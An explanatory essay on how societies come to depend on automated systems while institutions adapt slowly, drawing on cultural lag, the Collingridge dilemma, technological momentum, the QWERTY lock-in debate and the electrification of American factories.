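# Gradual dependence on automated systems and slow institutional adaptation

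## The argument and the ideas it rests on

People depend on an automated system when losing it would cause serious harm before a substitute could be working. This dependence tends to build up slowly. People and organisations adopt a technology for ordinary reasons, older methods fall out of use, and law and public debate catch up years later, if at all. Sociologists and historians have described parts of this process for about a century, mostly with factories and power grids in mind. The spread of AI has revived and sharpened an old worry that a population could end up exposed to systems it cannot replace.

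In an invented example, a city buys payroll software when eight of its clerks know how to work out the wages of 6,000 employees from time sheets, tax tables and the union agreement. The software is faster and makes fewer mistakes, so the city stops hiring people who know the manual method. Ten years later, one of the eight is left, the paper time sheets are gone, and the overtime rules are recorded mainly as settings in the supplier's product. If the software fails three days before payday, the city cannot pay its staff. It has no fallback, meaning another way of doing the task that is kept ready in case the main system fails or its supplier withdraws it. No one at city hall decided to give up the fallback, but every year they chose not to spend money on a skill that no one was using.

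Generalised, the argument runs as follows:

1. Organisations decide on adoption locally, and adoption rewards them at once.
2. Adoption wears away the alternatives: skills, staff, equipment, other suppliers.
3. Revising a society's shared priorities takes evidence, agreement and law, which are slow.
4. So the cost of leaving a technology can outgrow the ability to leave it.

Everything before the "so" is an empirical claim and could be false. On the rewards of adoption, *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, says that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate, concrete and private, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and collective. The payroll office fits this pattern because the city saves money this year, while the missed payday, if it ever comes, falls on 6,000 households. A record of adopters who mostly waited for collective approval,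 or who paid for years before they gained anything, would count against the claim. Some technologies surely fit that description, so the claim is safer for a software subscription than for a power station.

The wearing away of alternatives happens partly through deskilling: people lose an ability through disuse, or newcomers never acquire it, after a machine takes over the task. Here the refuting evidence would be organisations that, years after automating, can still do the work by hand at a useful speed without having paid to keep that ability. (If they did pay for it, through drills or training, the erosion is avoidable, which is good news but a different finding.)

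The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* reviews case studies from 1896 to 2000 and finds many in which early warnings, and even "loud and late" ones, went unheeded. This is evidence that institutions revise rules slowly, but a book about late lessons will tend to include cases of late response. The review also considers the harm of restricting innovation too much, so delay is not always a mistake. A representative sample of technologies in which rules usually changed while a fallback still existed would refute the claim for practical purposes.

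The conclusion holds only if institutions adapt more slowly than skills erode. If skills last twenty years and a legislature takes ten to act, it acts before they are lost. The conclusion also assumes that switching costs, meaning whatever a user must spend, relearn or give up to leave one system for another, do not fall in the meantime, though they sometimes do when a cheaper substitute appears. Because the conclusion is about what can happen, one successful exit would not disprove it.

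The argument concerns dependence that people would want to reconsider but no longer can. Dependence is not bad in itself; a hospital, for example, is right to depend on electricity. The claim that people could permanently lose the ability to reconsider their dependence is stronger and needs further premises.

### Cultural lag

In 1922, the American sociologist William Ogburn gave the slowness of institutions its best-known name, "cultural lag". He separated material culture (machines, factories, houses, raw materials) from what he called adaptive culture, the customs and laws through which people adjust to material conditions. He argued that material conditions usually change first, and the lag is the period when the old rules persist even though they no longer fit. He allowed for exceptions, writing that a society with enough foresight and control could adapt in advance, but he thought this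 was rare.

Ogburn tested his idea mainly on the treatment of industrial accidents in the United States. Under the common law an injured worker had to sue the employer for negligence, and from around 1840 courts let employers escape liability if the worker had accepted the ordinary risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt by a fellow employee's mistake. Ogburn thought individual liability worked reasonably well for farms and workshops with simple tools, where accidents were few, but badly for railways and steel mills. He had no accident statistics for the early years, so he estimated deaths from a later rate. About 3.5 million men held industrial jobs in 1870, and at the 1913 death rate of roughly one per thousand, about 3,500 of them would have died at work that year. He concluded that the country had needed workmen's compensation laws, which pay the injured without a lawsuit,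 since some time between 1850 and 1870. It got them around 1915, a lag of about half a century.

The new rule took about forty years of that half-century to get started and about ten to spread. Maryland, Montana and New York passed early compensation laws, but courts struck them all down as unconstitutional. At the beginning of 1912, five states had acts in force. By 1916 there were 29, and by January 1922 all but six of the 48 states had them. In this case, at least, the slow part was getting to where a legislature would pass a law and a court would let it stand.

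One objection is that deciding what counts as lagging takes a judgement. Ogburn's end date comes from the statute books, but his start date is when he thought the laws ought to have existed, and a factory owner of 1870 would have disputed it. C. Wright Mills, another American sociologist, complained in 1959 that the theory disguises judgements as statements about a sequence in time. *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, a study of how the idea survived its critics, argues that much of its appeal was that social scientists could take sides on public questions while appearing to measure something.

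A more modest measure, the adaptation lag, is the time between the appearance of good evidence of a problem and a change in rules or practice to deal with it. This is usually shorter. Germany enacted workers' compensation in the 1880s, so American legislators had at least a working foreign model from then on, and counting from that point gives about thirty years rather than fifty. What counts as "good evidence" is still a judgement, but two people who disagree about what the law ought to be might agree on when the evidence appeared.

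### The Collingridge dilemma

Ogburn's account does not explain why societies do not act sooner. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, offered an answer in 1980, which Genus and Stirling (2018) describe in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. People could easily change a technology while it is new, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, "control has become costly and slow".

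Collingridge used "entrenchment" for the hardening that happens in between, and "control cost" for the cost of applying a remedy to a decision that turns out to be mistaken. One of his mechanisms, the hedging circle, comes from energy planning. To be safe, planners forecast high demand and build large plants to meet it. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, demand rises, and the forecast looks correct. Something similar can happen in the payroll office, where manual work gets no budget because nobody does it, and the lack of a budget keeps anyone from starting.

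He therefore recommended keeping several technical options open, preferring many small units to a few large ones, and choosing whatever has low fixed costs when the cost of correcting an error is unknown. He accepted that this gives up some economies of scale. His warning signs of inflexibility were long lead times, large unit size, heavy capital needs and reliance on specialised infrastructure, and he applied them to nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. Payroll software would show few of these signs, since it is cheap and quick to install. His list omits loss of skill, which makes payroll software hard to leave once its users can no longer do the work without it.

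The historical record counts against the extreme form of Collingridge's dilemma. The dilemma is better read as a description of what happens by default. *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to decades of success in controlling pollution from new technologies, because a new machine may still emit a pollutant that regulators already know how to measure and limit. Civil aviation and nuclear power are harder to analyse, but the article counts them as successes too, because a fairly small number of competent organisations run them and engineers can build in layers of backup. *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) adds that Collingridge himself criticised the dilemma and worked on ways to keep technologies controllable.

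Dependence is probably not among the easiest risks to manage. The UCLA article's list of risks that societies handle badly includes those that come from broad, loosely defined capabilities and those that depend on how people and institutions respond to an innovation. Whether an office stops training its clerks depends on that response, and inspecting the software would not reveal it. The article also counts late control as a success only where the delay is tolerable and nothing irreversible happens in the meantime, and losing a skill is at least hard to reverse. However, deskilling is a familiar mechanism, so an institution that wanted to watch for it would know where to look.

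Collingridge's remedies also have a gap. Genus and Stirling note that he wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say in decisions about it, but that he gave no guidance on how to identify them beforehand or secure them any influence against stronger interests. His remedies therefore do little to speed up reaching agreement, which is one of the slow steps in the argument.

### Technological momentum

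Thomas Hughes, an American historian of technology, studied how electric power systems grew between 1880 and 1930. *Does Technology Drive History?*, a review of the debate, explains that he wanted a position between the view that technology determines society and the view that society constructs technology. He proposed that the balance between the two shifts as a system grows. *The Social Construction of Facts and Artifacts*, a set of study notes, quotes his claim that large systems "do not become autonomous; they acquire momentum".

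A system's momentum comes largely from organisations. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) quotes a passage in which Hughes lists businesses, government agencies, professional societies and educational institutions among the bodies that shape a system and add to its momentum. *Momentum*, an essay on the concept, gives the example of an airline industry, which needs airports built for its planes, trained pilots and mechanics, and arrangements for sharing airspace. Each of these has staff and budgets tied to the existing design. The essay adds that an organisation's early technical choices shape its culture, which then keeps it from exploring alternatives. People can therefore stop considering the alternatives, as well as stop keeping the equipment for them. In the payroll case, the accounting course drops manual payroll, the auditor asks for digital records and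 the tax office accepts only electronic filing. Even if the city kept its eight clerks, the auditor and the tax office might no longer accept their work.

Hughes's own research provides the best evidence that momentum does not make an outcome inevitable. American Heritage's *We Get the Technology We Deserve* (2025) recounts his finding that nervous town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for years. London is the more striking case because the effect lasted into the twentieth century there. Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, compares it with Chicago, where a few large stations fed a single system at low cost. Greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies. British engineers were competent, but since 1882 Parliament had regulated supply in ways that protected local governments. Their boundaries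 went back to the Middle Ages, and they did not want a network that outgrew their power to regulate it. As a result, electricity was expensive and Londoners used little of it.

Slow institutions complicate the argument because they sometimes hold up a technology's adoption instead of adapting to it late. Their slowness then delays both dependence on the technology and its benefits.

A second difficulty is circularity. If the only sign of a system's momentum is that it kept going, momentum cannot explain why it kept going. The concept is useful only where someone can show the momentum beforehand, by counting the jobs, training courses, contracts and regulations that depend on the system. Even then, beliefs may partly explain why the system continues. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle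 Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that influential people's belief in technology as the driver of history has real consequences, whether or not the belief is true. For example, a manager who thinks a system is inevitable has little reason to pay for a way out of it.

### Two ways of replacing a system

London's 65 utilities also show why counting suppliers can mislead. The city had 49 different types of supply system, so users could not necessarily switch easily from one company's current to another's. Whether a user can leave depends on what they would use instead, and there are two quite different possibilities.

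Supplier replacement means getting the same kind of automated system from a different supplier. The payroll office would need a competing product, its own records in a form the new product can read, and enough time to rebuild the overtime rules. A return to manual work means that people do the task without the automated system. The office would need forms, desks, clerks who know the method, and a tax authority willing to accept the results.

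An institution may be able to change the supplier of an automated system but not return to doing the work by hand. Ten years after automating its payroll, the city might be able to change supplier in four months but be unable to return to manual payroll by Friday at any price it could afford. The reverse also happens. A small charity may rely on a one-off program that nobody else sells, but its treasurer could do the sums by hand in an evening.

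Which option matters depends on what has gone wrong. Switching to a rival product helps if one supplier goes bankrupt or triples its price, but not if all the products share a flaw, if they all run on the same failed data centre, or if the public decides that it does not want machines doing this task at all. A competitive market can hide this weakness, because buyers who can choose among six products feel they have a free choice. Genus and Stirling report a related point from Collingridge, that competition can narrow the options because rivals all work on improving the same line of development and stop exploring others.

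### How fast a fallback disappears

The longer an institution takes to decide that it wants to stop relying on an automated system, and the faster its manual staff leave, the fewer people remain who can do the work by hand. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that 15% of the staff who can do a task by hand leave each year and nobody trains replacements. The share remaining after $t$ years is $0.85^t$. An institution that takes seven years to decide has about 32% of these staff left ($0.85^7 \approx 0.32$), while one that decides in two years has about 72%.

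The result changes if the institution trains new people each year, equal in number to a fixed share of the original staff, and they then leave at the same 15% rate.

| New staff trained each year, as a share of the original number | Remaining after 2 years | After 4 years | After 7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 52% | 32% |
| 5% | 82% | 68% | 55% |
| 10% | 91% | 84% | 77% |

With 5% training, the number levels off at one third of the original staff, where arrivals balance departures (0.05 divided by 0.15).

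A fallback seldom needs everyone who could originally do the work, so it can keep working until the number of capable staff drops below a minimum. If the city could pay wages by hand, late but in full, with half its original number of capable clerks, then without training the fallback would stop working after about 4.3 years, and a decision that took seven years would come too late. Training at 5% a year would extend the limit to about 8.5 years, so the same decision would come in time. It would also come in time without training if only 5% of the clerks left each year, because half would still remain after 13.5 years.

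The model is crude. It overstates how much work the remaining staff could do, because it treats them all as fully competent, although people who have not done a task for six years are rusty. It also holds the workload constant. If the city's payroll grew by 5% a year, the 32% who remain after seven years would cover only about 23% of the work. But the model also leaves out written procedures and retired clerks willing to come back for a month, both of which would reduce the loss.

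It also leaves out rebuilding, which delay makes slower because the people who still know the method must teach it, and fewer of them remain. Suppose that each experienced clerk can train one newcomer a year, and ignore further departures. An office that still has 72 of its original 100 clerks can return to full strength within a year. An office with 32 has 64 after one year and 96 after two, and while it rebuilds it still needs the system it has decided to leave.

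## The typewriter keyboard and the theory of lock-in

In the payroll example, the city loses its alternative because the people who could do the work leave. A technology can also be hard to give up while the alternative is still on sale. Economists call this lock-in when each user does better by staying than by switching alone, even if all might gain by switching together. Their usual example is the QWERTY keyboard, named for the first six letters of its top row. Since 1985 they have argued over whether QWERTY is a case of a market stuck with the wrong technology. The debate is useful for studying other technologies because both sides had to spell out what would count as proof.

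### How QWERTY became the standard

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) starts with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent on a writing machine in October 1867. The metal arms that carried the letters struck the paper from below, where the typist could not see the result, and they jammed when she hit keys in quick succession. Sholes spent about six years improving the machine and rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jamming. The arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over production in 1873, and its mechanics finished the layout. The machine cost $125 and sold badly. At the start of the 1880s, there cannot have been many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States.

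QWERTY therefore had only a small lead, and the engineering reason for its layout soon disappeared as rival makers built machines without the arms that jammed. Two of them, Hammond and Blickensderfer, used an "Ideal" keyboard whose home row held the letters DHIATENSOR, enough to spell over 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the American industry was converging on QWERTY, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of the rival machines began offering it as an option.

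David's explanation depends on touch typing, or typing without looking at the keys. It appeared late in the 1880s, and he says typists developed it on Remington's keyboard from the start. From then on, a typewriter was more useful to an office if local typists knew its layout, and learning a layout was more useful to a typist if many offices used it.

The second cause was economies of scale in the system as a whole. As more offices bought QWERTY machines, students had more reason to learn QWERTY, and the growing supply of QWERTY typists gave other offices more reason to buy the machines. This is a case of increasing returns, in which a technology becomes more attractive as more people use it.

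The third cause was that retraining typists was expensive. Manufacturers could put a different keyboard on their machines at a low and falling cost, while typists' investment in their habits kept growing, so it made economic sense to fit the machines to the typists. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, since a typist could take her new skill to another firm. No one coordinated the system as a whole. Lock-in set in about twenty years after Remington began production and less than ten after touch typing appeared.

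### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out how a small early lead could settle such a contest. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, models people choosing between technologies that improve as more people adopt them. A simple version has three assumptions:

1. Users arrive one at a time, and each chooses technology A or technology B for good.
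2. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order.
3. A user's payoff is her personal liking for the technology plus a fixed gain for every earlier adopter of it.

Take a user who prefers A. She values A at $a$ and B at $b$, and each earlier adopter adds $g$. If $n_A$ people have already chosen A and $n_B$ have chosen B, then A is worth $a + g n_A$ to her and B is worth $b + g n_B$. She chooses B against her own preference when

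$$b + g n_B > a + g n_A, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad n_B - n_A > \frac{a-b}{g}.$$

A user who prefers A switches to B once B's lead in adopters exceeds her preference gap divided by the gain per adopter. With a gap of 10 and a gain of 0.5, she switches once B leads by more than 20 adopters. At a lead of 21, B's extra adopters are worth 10.5 to her, more than the 10 she gives up. Users who prefer B switch to A in the same way if A gets that far ahead.

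While neither technology leads by more than 20 users, each new user picks the one they prefer. The lead moves one step either way at random with each arrival, like a running count of heads minus tails. Such a count eventually passes any fixed limit, and here one technology reaches a lead of 21 after 441 arrivals on average. Once B leads by 21, even users who prefer A choose B, so every later arrival adds to B's lead.

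B can win even when A would be better overall. Suppose the users who prefer B do so only mildly, with a gap of 5, so that they switch once A leads by more than 10. It would then be better overall for everyone to use A, because A's supporters lose 10 by using B, while B's supporters lose only 5 by using A. A wins more often because it needs a lead of only 11, while B needs a lead of 21. But B still wins in 11 cases out of 32, or about 34% of the time.

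Arthur also concluded that standard taxes and subsidies could not easily change the outcome, and the example shows why. To get a user who prefers A to choose it, a government would have to pay her more than 5 when B leads by 30, more than 40 when B leads by 100, and more than 90 when B leads by 200. Each new user of B raises the subsidy needed, so delay makes a correction more expensive even though nobody in the model forgets a skill.

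The result depends on the gains from adoption growing without limit. If other users could never add more than 8 to a technology's value, nobody with a preference gap of 10 would switch, and both technologies would survive. Users in this version also never look ahead, and nobody owns either technology or can cut its price to win early customers. The theory's main critics first examined the evidence on keyboards, then concentrated on these large simplifications.

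### The evidence on a better keyboard

In the 1930s August Dvorak, a professor at the University of Washington, patented a layout that puts the most used letters under the strongest fingers. David's 1985 article repeated the claim that US Navy experiments in the 1940s had shown the layout's gain in speed would repay the cost of retraining within the first ten days of full-time work. On this evidence, David wrote that the industry had standardised "on the wrong system".

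After a search, the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis found a copy of the Navy study at a Vermont organisation that promoted Dvorak keyboards. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), they concluded that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. *Typing Errors* (1996), their article for general readers in *Reason*, retells the case and describes the 1944 experiment in detail.

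The Navy retrained 14 typists on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. They began at an average of 32 words per minute and reached 56 after 83 hours, a gain of 75%. Another 18 typists, who retrained on QWERTY, began at 29 and gained 28%. It is unclear from the report how the Navy chose either group, or whether the QWERTY typists had newly overhauled machines, as the Dvorak typists did. The experimenters measured the Dvorak group's gain from its first test to its last. For the QWERTY group, they compared the average of the first four tests with the average of the last four, because three of those typists started with a net speed of zero. Typists improve from test to test, so averaging shrinks the measured gain. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging the first four tests alone cut the QWERTY group's measured gain by almost half.

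There was also a conflict of interest. Earle Strong, a professor at Pennsylvania State University, reported that Dvorak, who was then a naval officer and the Navy's leading expert in time-and-motion studies, had conducted the experiment himself. He owned the patent. (Strong was not a bystander either, since he later ran the main study that went against Dvorak.)

The claim that retraining paid for itself in ten days was suspicious in itself. As Liebowitz and Margolis point out, it implies a return of about 2,200% a year, and employers with large typing pools are unlikely to have all turned that down. The claim is also hard to reconcile with David's own theory. If the payback were that quick, a firm could have retrained its typists and bought Dvorak machines without waiting for others, and high switching costs could not explain why none did.

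By December 1955, according to Time's *Goods & Services* (1955), the US government was about to test the new keyboard, which was supposed to raise the average typist's speed by 35%. Strong ran the test for the General Services Administration, the agency that handles federal purchasing, and reported in 1956. He retrained ten government typists on Dvorak, and they needed well over 25 days, at four hours a day, to get back to their old QWERTY speeds. They then kept training alongside ten QWERTY typists of matching skill, who improved faster. Strong concluded that retraining would never pay for itself and advised the government to give its typists more QWERTY practice instead.

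This experiment was small but better than the Navy's. Its results apply directly to an employer deciding whether to retrain its current typists, but less to beginners, who have no old speed to recover or habits to unlearn. Other studies suggest that the difference between the layouts is small. Six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training, and typists in an Oregon State University study reached up to 97.6% of their old speed after 100 hours. Neither study gave a comparison group extra practice on QWERTY. Studies of hand and finger movements found differences of only a few percentage points.

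Liebowitz and Margolis also dispute the idea that QWERTY won because its rivals never had a fair chance. Typing contests were common in the late 1880s, and rival machines sometimes did very well. In February 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words per minute for five minutes on a Caligraph, which had a different layout, and a colleague typed 129 blindfolded. These results weaken David's claim that touch typing was tied to QWERTY from the beginning. They weaken Arthur's model less, because it predicts close competition until one technology gets far enough ahead.

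### Three degrees of path dependence

Even if Dvorak's keyboard were better, its lack of success would not by itself prove that the market had failed. A process is path dependent when its outcome depends on earlier events, including chance ones. *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1995) distinguishes three degrees of path dependence and illustrates them with the contest between the VHS and Betamax video formats.

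- **First degree:** history decides the outcome but does no harm. If the two formats had been equally good, chance might have picked VHS and nobody would have lost by it.
- **Second degree:** the outcome proves worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when they chose. This would fit if Betamax had turned out years later to have more room for improvement.
- **Third degree:** people end up with a worse outcome although someone knew of a better one, or could have, and a feasible arrangement would have achieved it. This would fit if most buyers had preferred Betamax from the start but each thought that the others wanted VHS.

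Only third-degree path dependence is an error that anyone could have remedied. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that it should be rare, because it requires that someone knows which technology is better, that the people adopting the other one know little beyond their own immediate payoff, and that whoever has the knowledge fails to profit from it. Normally, they say, the owner of the better technology could subsidise early users and recover the cost from later ones, and the owner of the worse technology could not afford to match the offer because the worse technology produces less value to share.

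The history of video recorders gives some support to critics of the lock-in theory. Sony had almost two years of near-monopoly in the United States before VHS went on sale there in 1977. VHS could record for four hours and Betamax for only two, and within months VHS was outselling Betamax. Betamax lost its early lead to the format buyers preferred, even though compatibility brought strong gains in this market.

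Keyboards fit this reasoning less well. Dvorak could patent a layout, but no one could own the typists' skill, and any firm that paid for training risked losing the typist to a competitor. Foresight does not reliably prevent lock-in either, and Arthur found that rational expectations about what later users will choose can make it worse. If buyers expect everyone else to choose technology A, it is sensible for each of them to choose A, even when all would do better with B.

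Some experimental evidence also supports Liebowitz and Margolis. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) reports that Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up laboratory markets and found no cases in which participants stayed with an inferior product. That counts against a general tendency towards bad choices. But a laboratory session is too short to build up the years of habit that David thought made QWERTY hard to leave.

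### David's reply

David declined for years to argue about the typing experiments. In *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, David (1999) explains that he regarded the keyboard as a simple illustration and thought the dispute over its efficiency distracted from the theory. He argues there about the burden of proof and does not defend the Navy study. Economic theory gives reason to expect markets to pick the best option only under certain conditions, and strong increasing returns violate them. He argues that where increasing returns are present, those who say the best technology won should therefore have to show it.

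David also thought his critics reasoned in a circle. The economist Deirdre McCloskey had asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had not found it profitable to switch to a better keyboard. In his view, treating this question as a test assumed that markets correct their failures, which was the point in dispute. The objection is fair, but McCloskey's question still has some force against the 1985 article, because a switch that paid for itself in ten days would have been profitable for a single company acting alone.

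David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, discusses the three degrees. He writes that he and Arthur had used "lock-in" for any stable state that a system cannot leave without an outside shock. Such a state may be the best one available, only as good as others, or one that everyone regrets. He thinks his critics made the serious kind nearly impossible by definition. They count a mistake only when people would still gain after paying every cost of organising the escape, but in that case rational people would already have escaped. Their definition also doesn't count the cost of escape as a loss, although a better choice at the start might have avoided it.

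Liebowitz and Margolis's definition leaves some room for such cases, since it includes improvements that were feasible at some time in the past. David's complaint still identifies a real loss. Suppose switching would cost a society 100 and bring it 80. Not switching is now the right decision, but if someone could have foreseen the problem and chosen differently at no extra cost, the society is 80 worse off than it needed to be. People also spend money working around a bad choice. Comparing two keyboards today also leaves out whatever typists put up with on earlier machines. David expected the largest losses where a technology is embedded in many other activities, which would describe roads and suburbs better than typewriters.

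The two sides disagreed less about policy than their tone suggests. Liebowitz and Margolis worried that talk of lock-in would encourage governments to pick technologies. David wrote that governments should usually keep options open instead, for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would, and gather information before the market settles on a standard. This resembles Collingridge's advice. David acknowledged the drawback that people go without the benefits of a standard while they wait.

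### Switching costs and proof of a mistake

The dispute provides good evidence that switching costs are high, much of it cited by the sceptics themselves. Strong's typists needed more than 100 hours on Dvorak to regain their old speed. If Dvorak were 5% faster, and those hours counted as lost, a typist would need about 2,000 hours of typing to recover them (100 divided by 0.05). That is roughly a year for a full-time typist and eight years for someone who types for an hour each working day, so many people could sensibly stay with a slightly worse keyboard for life.

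Typists may not need to switch layouts together. Liebowitz and Margolis note that someone with a computer can now change its layout at almost no cost, so the main remaining obstacle is each person's own retraining. Railways are a clearer case of users keeping one another from switching. *Path Dependence*, an overview of the subject in economic history, says that new lines nearly always adopted the track gauge of the lines they connected to, even when engineers favoured another, and that existing railways were reluctant to convert unless their neighbours did.

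The keyboard is also a case of lock-in with very little dependence. If every QWERTY keyboard vanished, typists could switch to another layout or write by hand the same day, though they would work slowly for some weeks. The US government took about twenty years from Dvorak's patent to run a serious test. The delay did no obvious harm, because the Dvorak layout was still available to test and the result favoured keeping QWERTY.

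A claim that a society is stuck with a worse option needs evidence of how well the alternative works. The age of a technology and the difficulty of leaving it are not evidence of this. For keyboards, Strong needed twenty typists, some modified machines and a few months to get that evidence. It would be much harder to get for a task that people have stopped doing by hand. The city with automated payroll would have to find and train clerks before it could learn how well manual payroll works today.

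## Electric power in factories: forty years from invention to reorganisation

American factories took about forty years to get from their first electric motors to a way of working designed around them, nearly as long as the lag Ogburn described in the law on industrial accidents. To get the full benefit of electricity, a factory owner in 1890 had to change the machines, the building and the order of the work, and most owners took decades to do it. This slow adoption complicates the dependence argument's assumption that people adopt technologies faster than institutions can respond.

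### From one engine to many motors

In most steam-powered factories a single engine drove all the machines through a system of shafts and belts, which *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes. The engine turned a line shaft, a metal shaft usually three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried the motion from the line shaft to shorter shafts and from those to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the line shaft. More belts ran through holes in the ceiling to the floors above. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use, and one broken shaft could stop a whole room.

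Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, the year after Thomas Edison began selling power. In 1889 they had just over 15,000 horsepower of electric motors, about 0.25 per cent of their total capacity for driving machinery.

Most early buyers put an electric motor where the steam engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the steam engines they replaced, and one of them drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts. The mill could now use water power from a dam upriver, and it had to replace only the power source in a system its staff already understood.

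In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. They could then switch off a group that had no work, and put machines that did related jobs in the same shop. Firms that did this typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3% of the cost of a product, so even the largest of these savings cut total costs by less than 1%.

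The bigger gains came from giving each machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Managers could place machines in the order the work passed through them, and cranes could travel overhead where the shafts had been. The US Government Printing Office fitted in forty more presses without enlarging its building. Walls and roofs no longer had to carry heavy shafts. Firms could also lay out production in a line on a single storey, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (1999). In 1901 Francis Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that electric driving often raised output by 20 to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workers. He was summarising manufacturers' reports, and satisfied owners may have been more willing to report than disappointed ones, but even half that gain would have far exceeded the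 saving in coal.

The national figures show how late these gains arrived. Devine gives the motors' share of power, and the productivity changes below are calculated from indexes he takes from the economist John Kendrick.

| Year | Electric motors' share of capacity for driving machinery | Output per hour worked, change over ten years | Output per unit of capital, change over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
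| 1899 | Under 5% | +15% | −10% |
| 1909 | About 25% | +14% | −15% |
| 1919 | 53% | +12% | −18% |
| 1929 | 78% | +72% | +52% |

By 1919 electric motors supplied more than half the power in factories but had done little to raise productivity. By David and Wright's measure, which compares output with labour and capital together, manufacturing productivity grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, and then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups, so the cause was probably general rather than a few lucky inventions.

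Changes in the labour market were another general cause of the surge in American productivity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than ten years earlier, so employers had good reason to use labour more carefully and hire more selectively. British factories also electrified quickly after the First World War, but productivity in British manufacturing grew by only 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, three times its pre-war rate but far below the American rate of the 1920s. Electrification seems to have made a surge possible without determining its size.

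### Four causes of delay

Old plant that still worked was probably the main obstacle. David and Wright attribute the slow pace before the 1920s largely to the fact that it did not pay to replace factories designed for steam or water power while they were still serviceable. An owner could add motors to such a factory, but he could not move its walls. Firms built many new plants only when investment boomed in the 1920s. Devine likewise found that utilities had more success selling power to firms with new buildings than to firms that already generated their own electricity. (Some owners held out for a very long time. A shoe factory in Maine was still turning its line shafts with electric motors in 1962.)

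The price of power was a separate problem. In the early 1890s electricity was cheaper than steam for small workshops, but large plants found it expensive or could not buy enough of it. Steam turbines and bigger networks later brought the cost down, and utilities' rates fell substantially in real terms between 1914 and 1917. Politics contributed, because regulation of utilities had largely passed from town governments to the states, which allowed utilities to build regional networks of the kind that London's local authorities had prevented. Cheap power helps to explain why motors spread so fast after 1909, but not why productivity gains came only in the 1920s, since factories that used motors to turn their old shafts had the same cheap power.

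Adoption was slow partly because the machines needed redesigning. Toolmakers had always built them to be driven by a belt and pulley, and in 1901 they still did not generally make tools that could connect directly to a motor. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted 30% of their models. A 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the tool as only a "trend". Unit drive was also expensive to install, because each motor had to be powerful enough for its machine's heaviest load. The total motor capacity was often five to seven times what a single shared motor would have needed.

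Finally, the gains depended on expertise, and few people knew how to plan a factory without shafts. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend manufacturers motors and to do the engineering and installation for free, which suggests that it was losing sales because manufacturers lacked expertise. The new factories also needed workers who could read instructions, do arithmetic and adapt to changing routines. American high schools were producing more such workers by the 1920s, while in Britain apprenticeships were declining and no new form of technical schooling had replaced them.

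These four causes reinforced one another, so they can't be given exact weights. An owner with a sound old building had little reason to hire an engineer to plan a new one, and toolmakers had little reason to redesign machines for customers who still had shafts.

The reorganisation that made electricity worth having also made it harder for factories to return to steam. The Taftville mill could presumably have connected a steam engine to its old shafts again, but a firm in a light single-storey building, with a motor on every machine, would have had to rebuild. Manufacturers also came to buy more of their electricity. In 1909 they generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, and ten years later they bought it for 57%. Many kept generators that they could use if the utility failed, but their machines still needed electricity to run.

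### How long technologies take to reach a country

One industry in one country may not be typical. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, estimated adoption lags, the time from a technology's invention to its use in a country, for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The data cover 1820 to 2003 and include steamships, railways, telephones, electricity, cars and the internet. The average lag was 45 years. An earlier draft (Comin and Hobijn, 2008), which describes the method in detail, put the average at 47 years.

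For most countries nobody recorded when a technology first arrived, so the two economists inferred the date from how its use grew later. In simplified form, their model of use is

$$y = \beta_1 + \beta_2 t + \beta_3 \ln(t - \tau - D).$$

Here $y$ is the logarithm of the amount in use (tonnes of steamships, say), $t$ is the current year, $\tau$ is the year of invention and $D$ is the adoption lag. The first term reflects how heavily the country uses the technology, and the second is a steady trend. The last term rises with the number of years since adoption, steeply at first and then more slowly. Between 1950 and 1960 it rises by $\ln(20/10) \approx 0.69$ in a country that adopted the technology in 1940, but only by $\ln(60/50) \approx 0.18$ in one that adopted it in 1900. After allowing for national income, Comin and Hobijn could therefore work backwards from the bend in a country's curve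 to its adoption date. For steam and motor ships, they estimated 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

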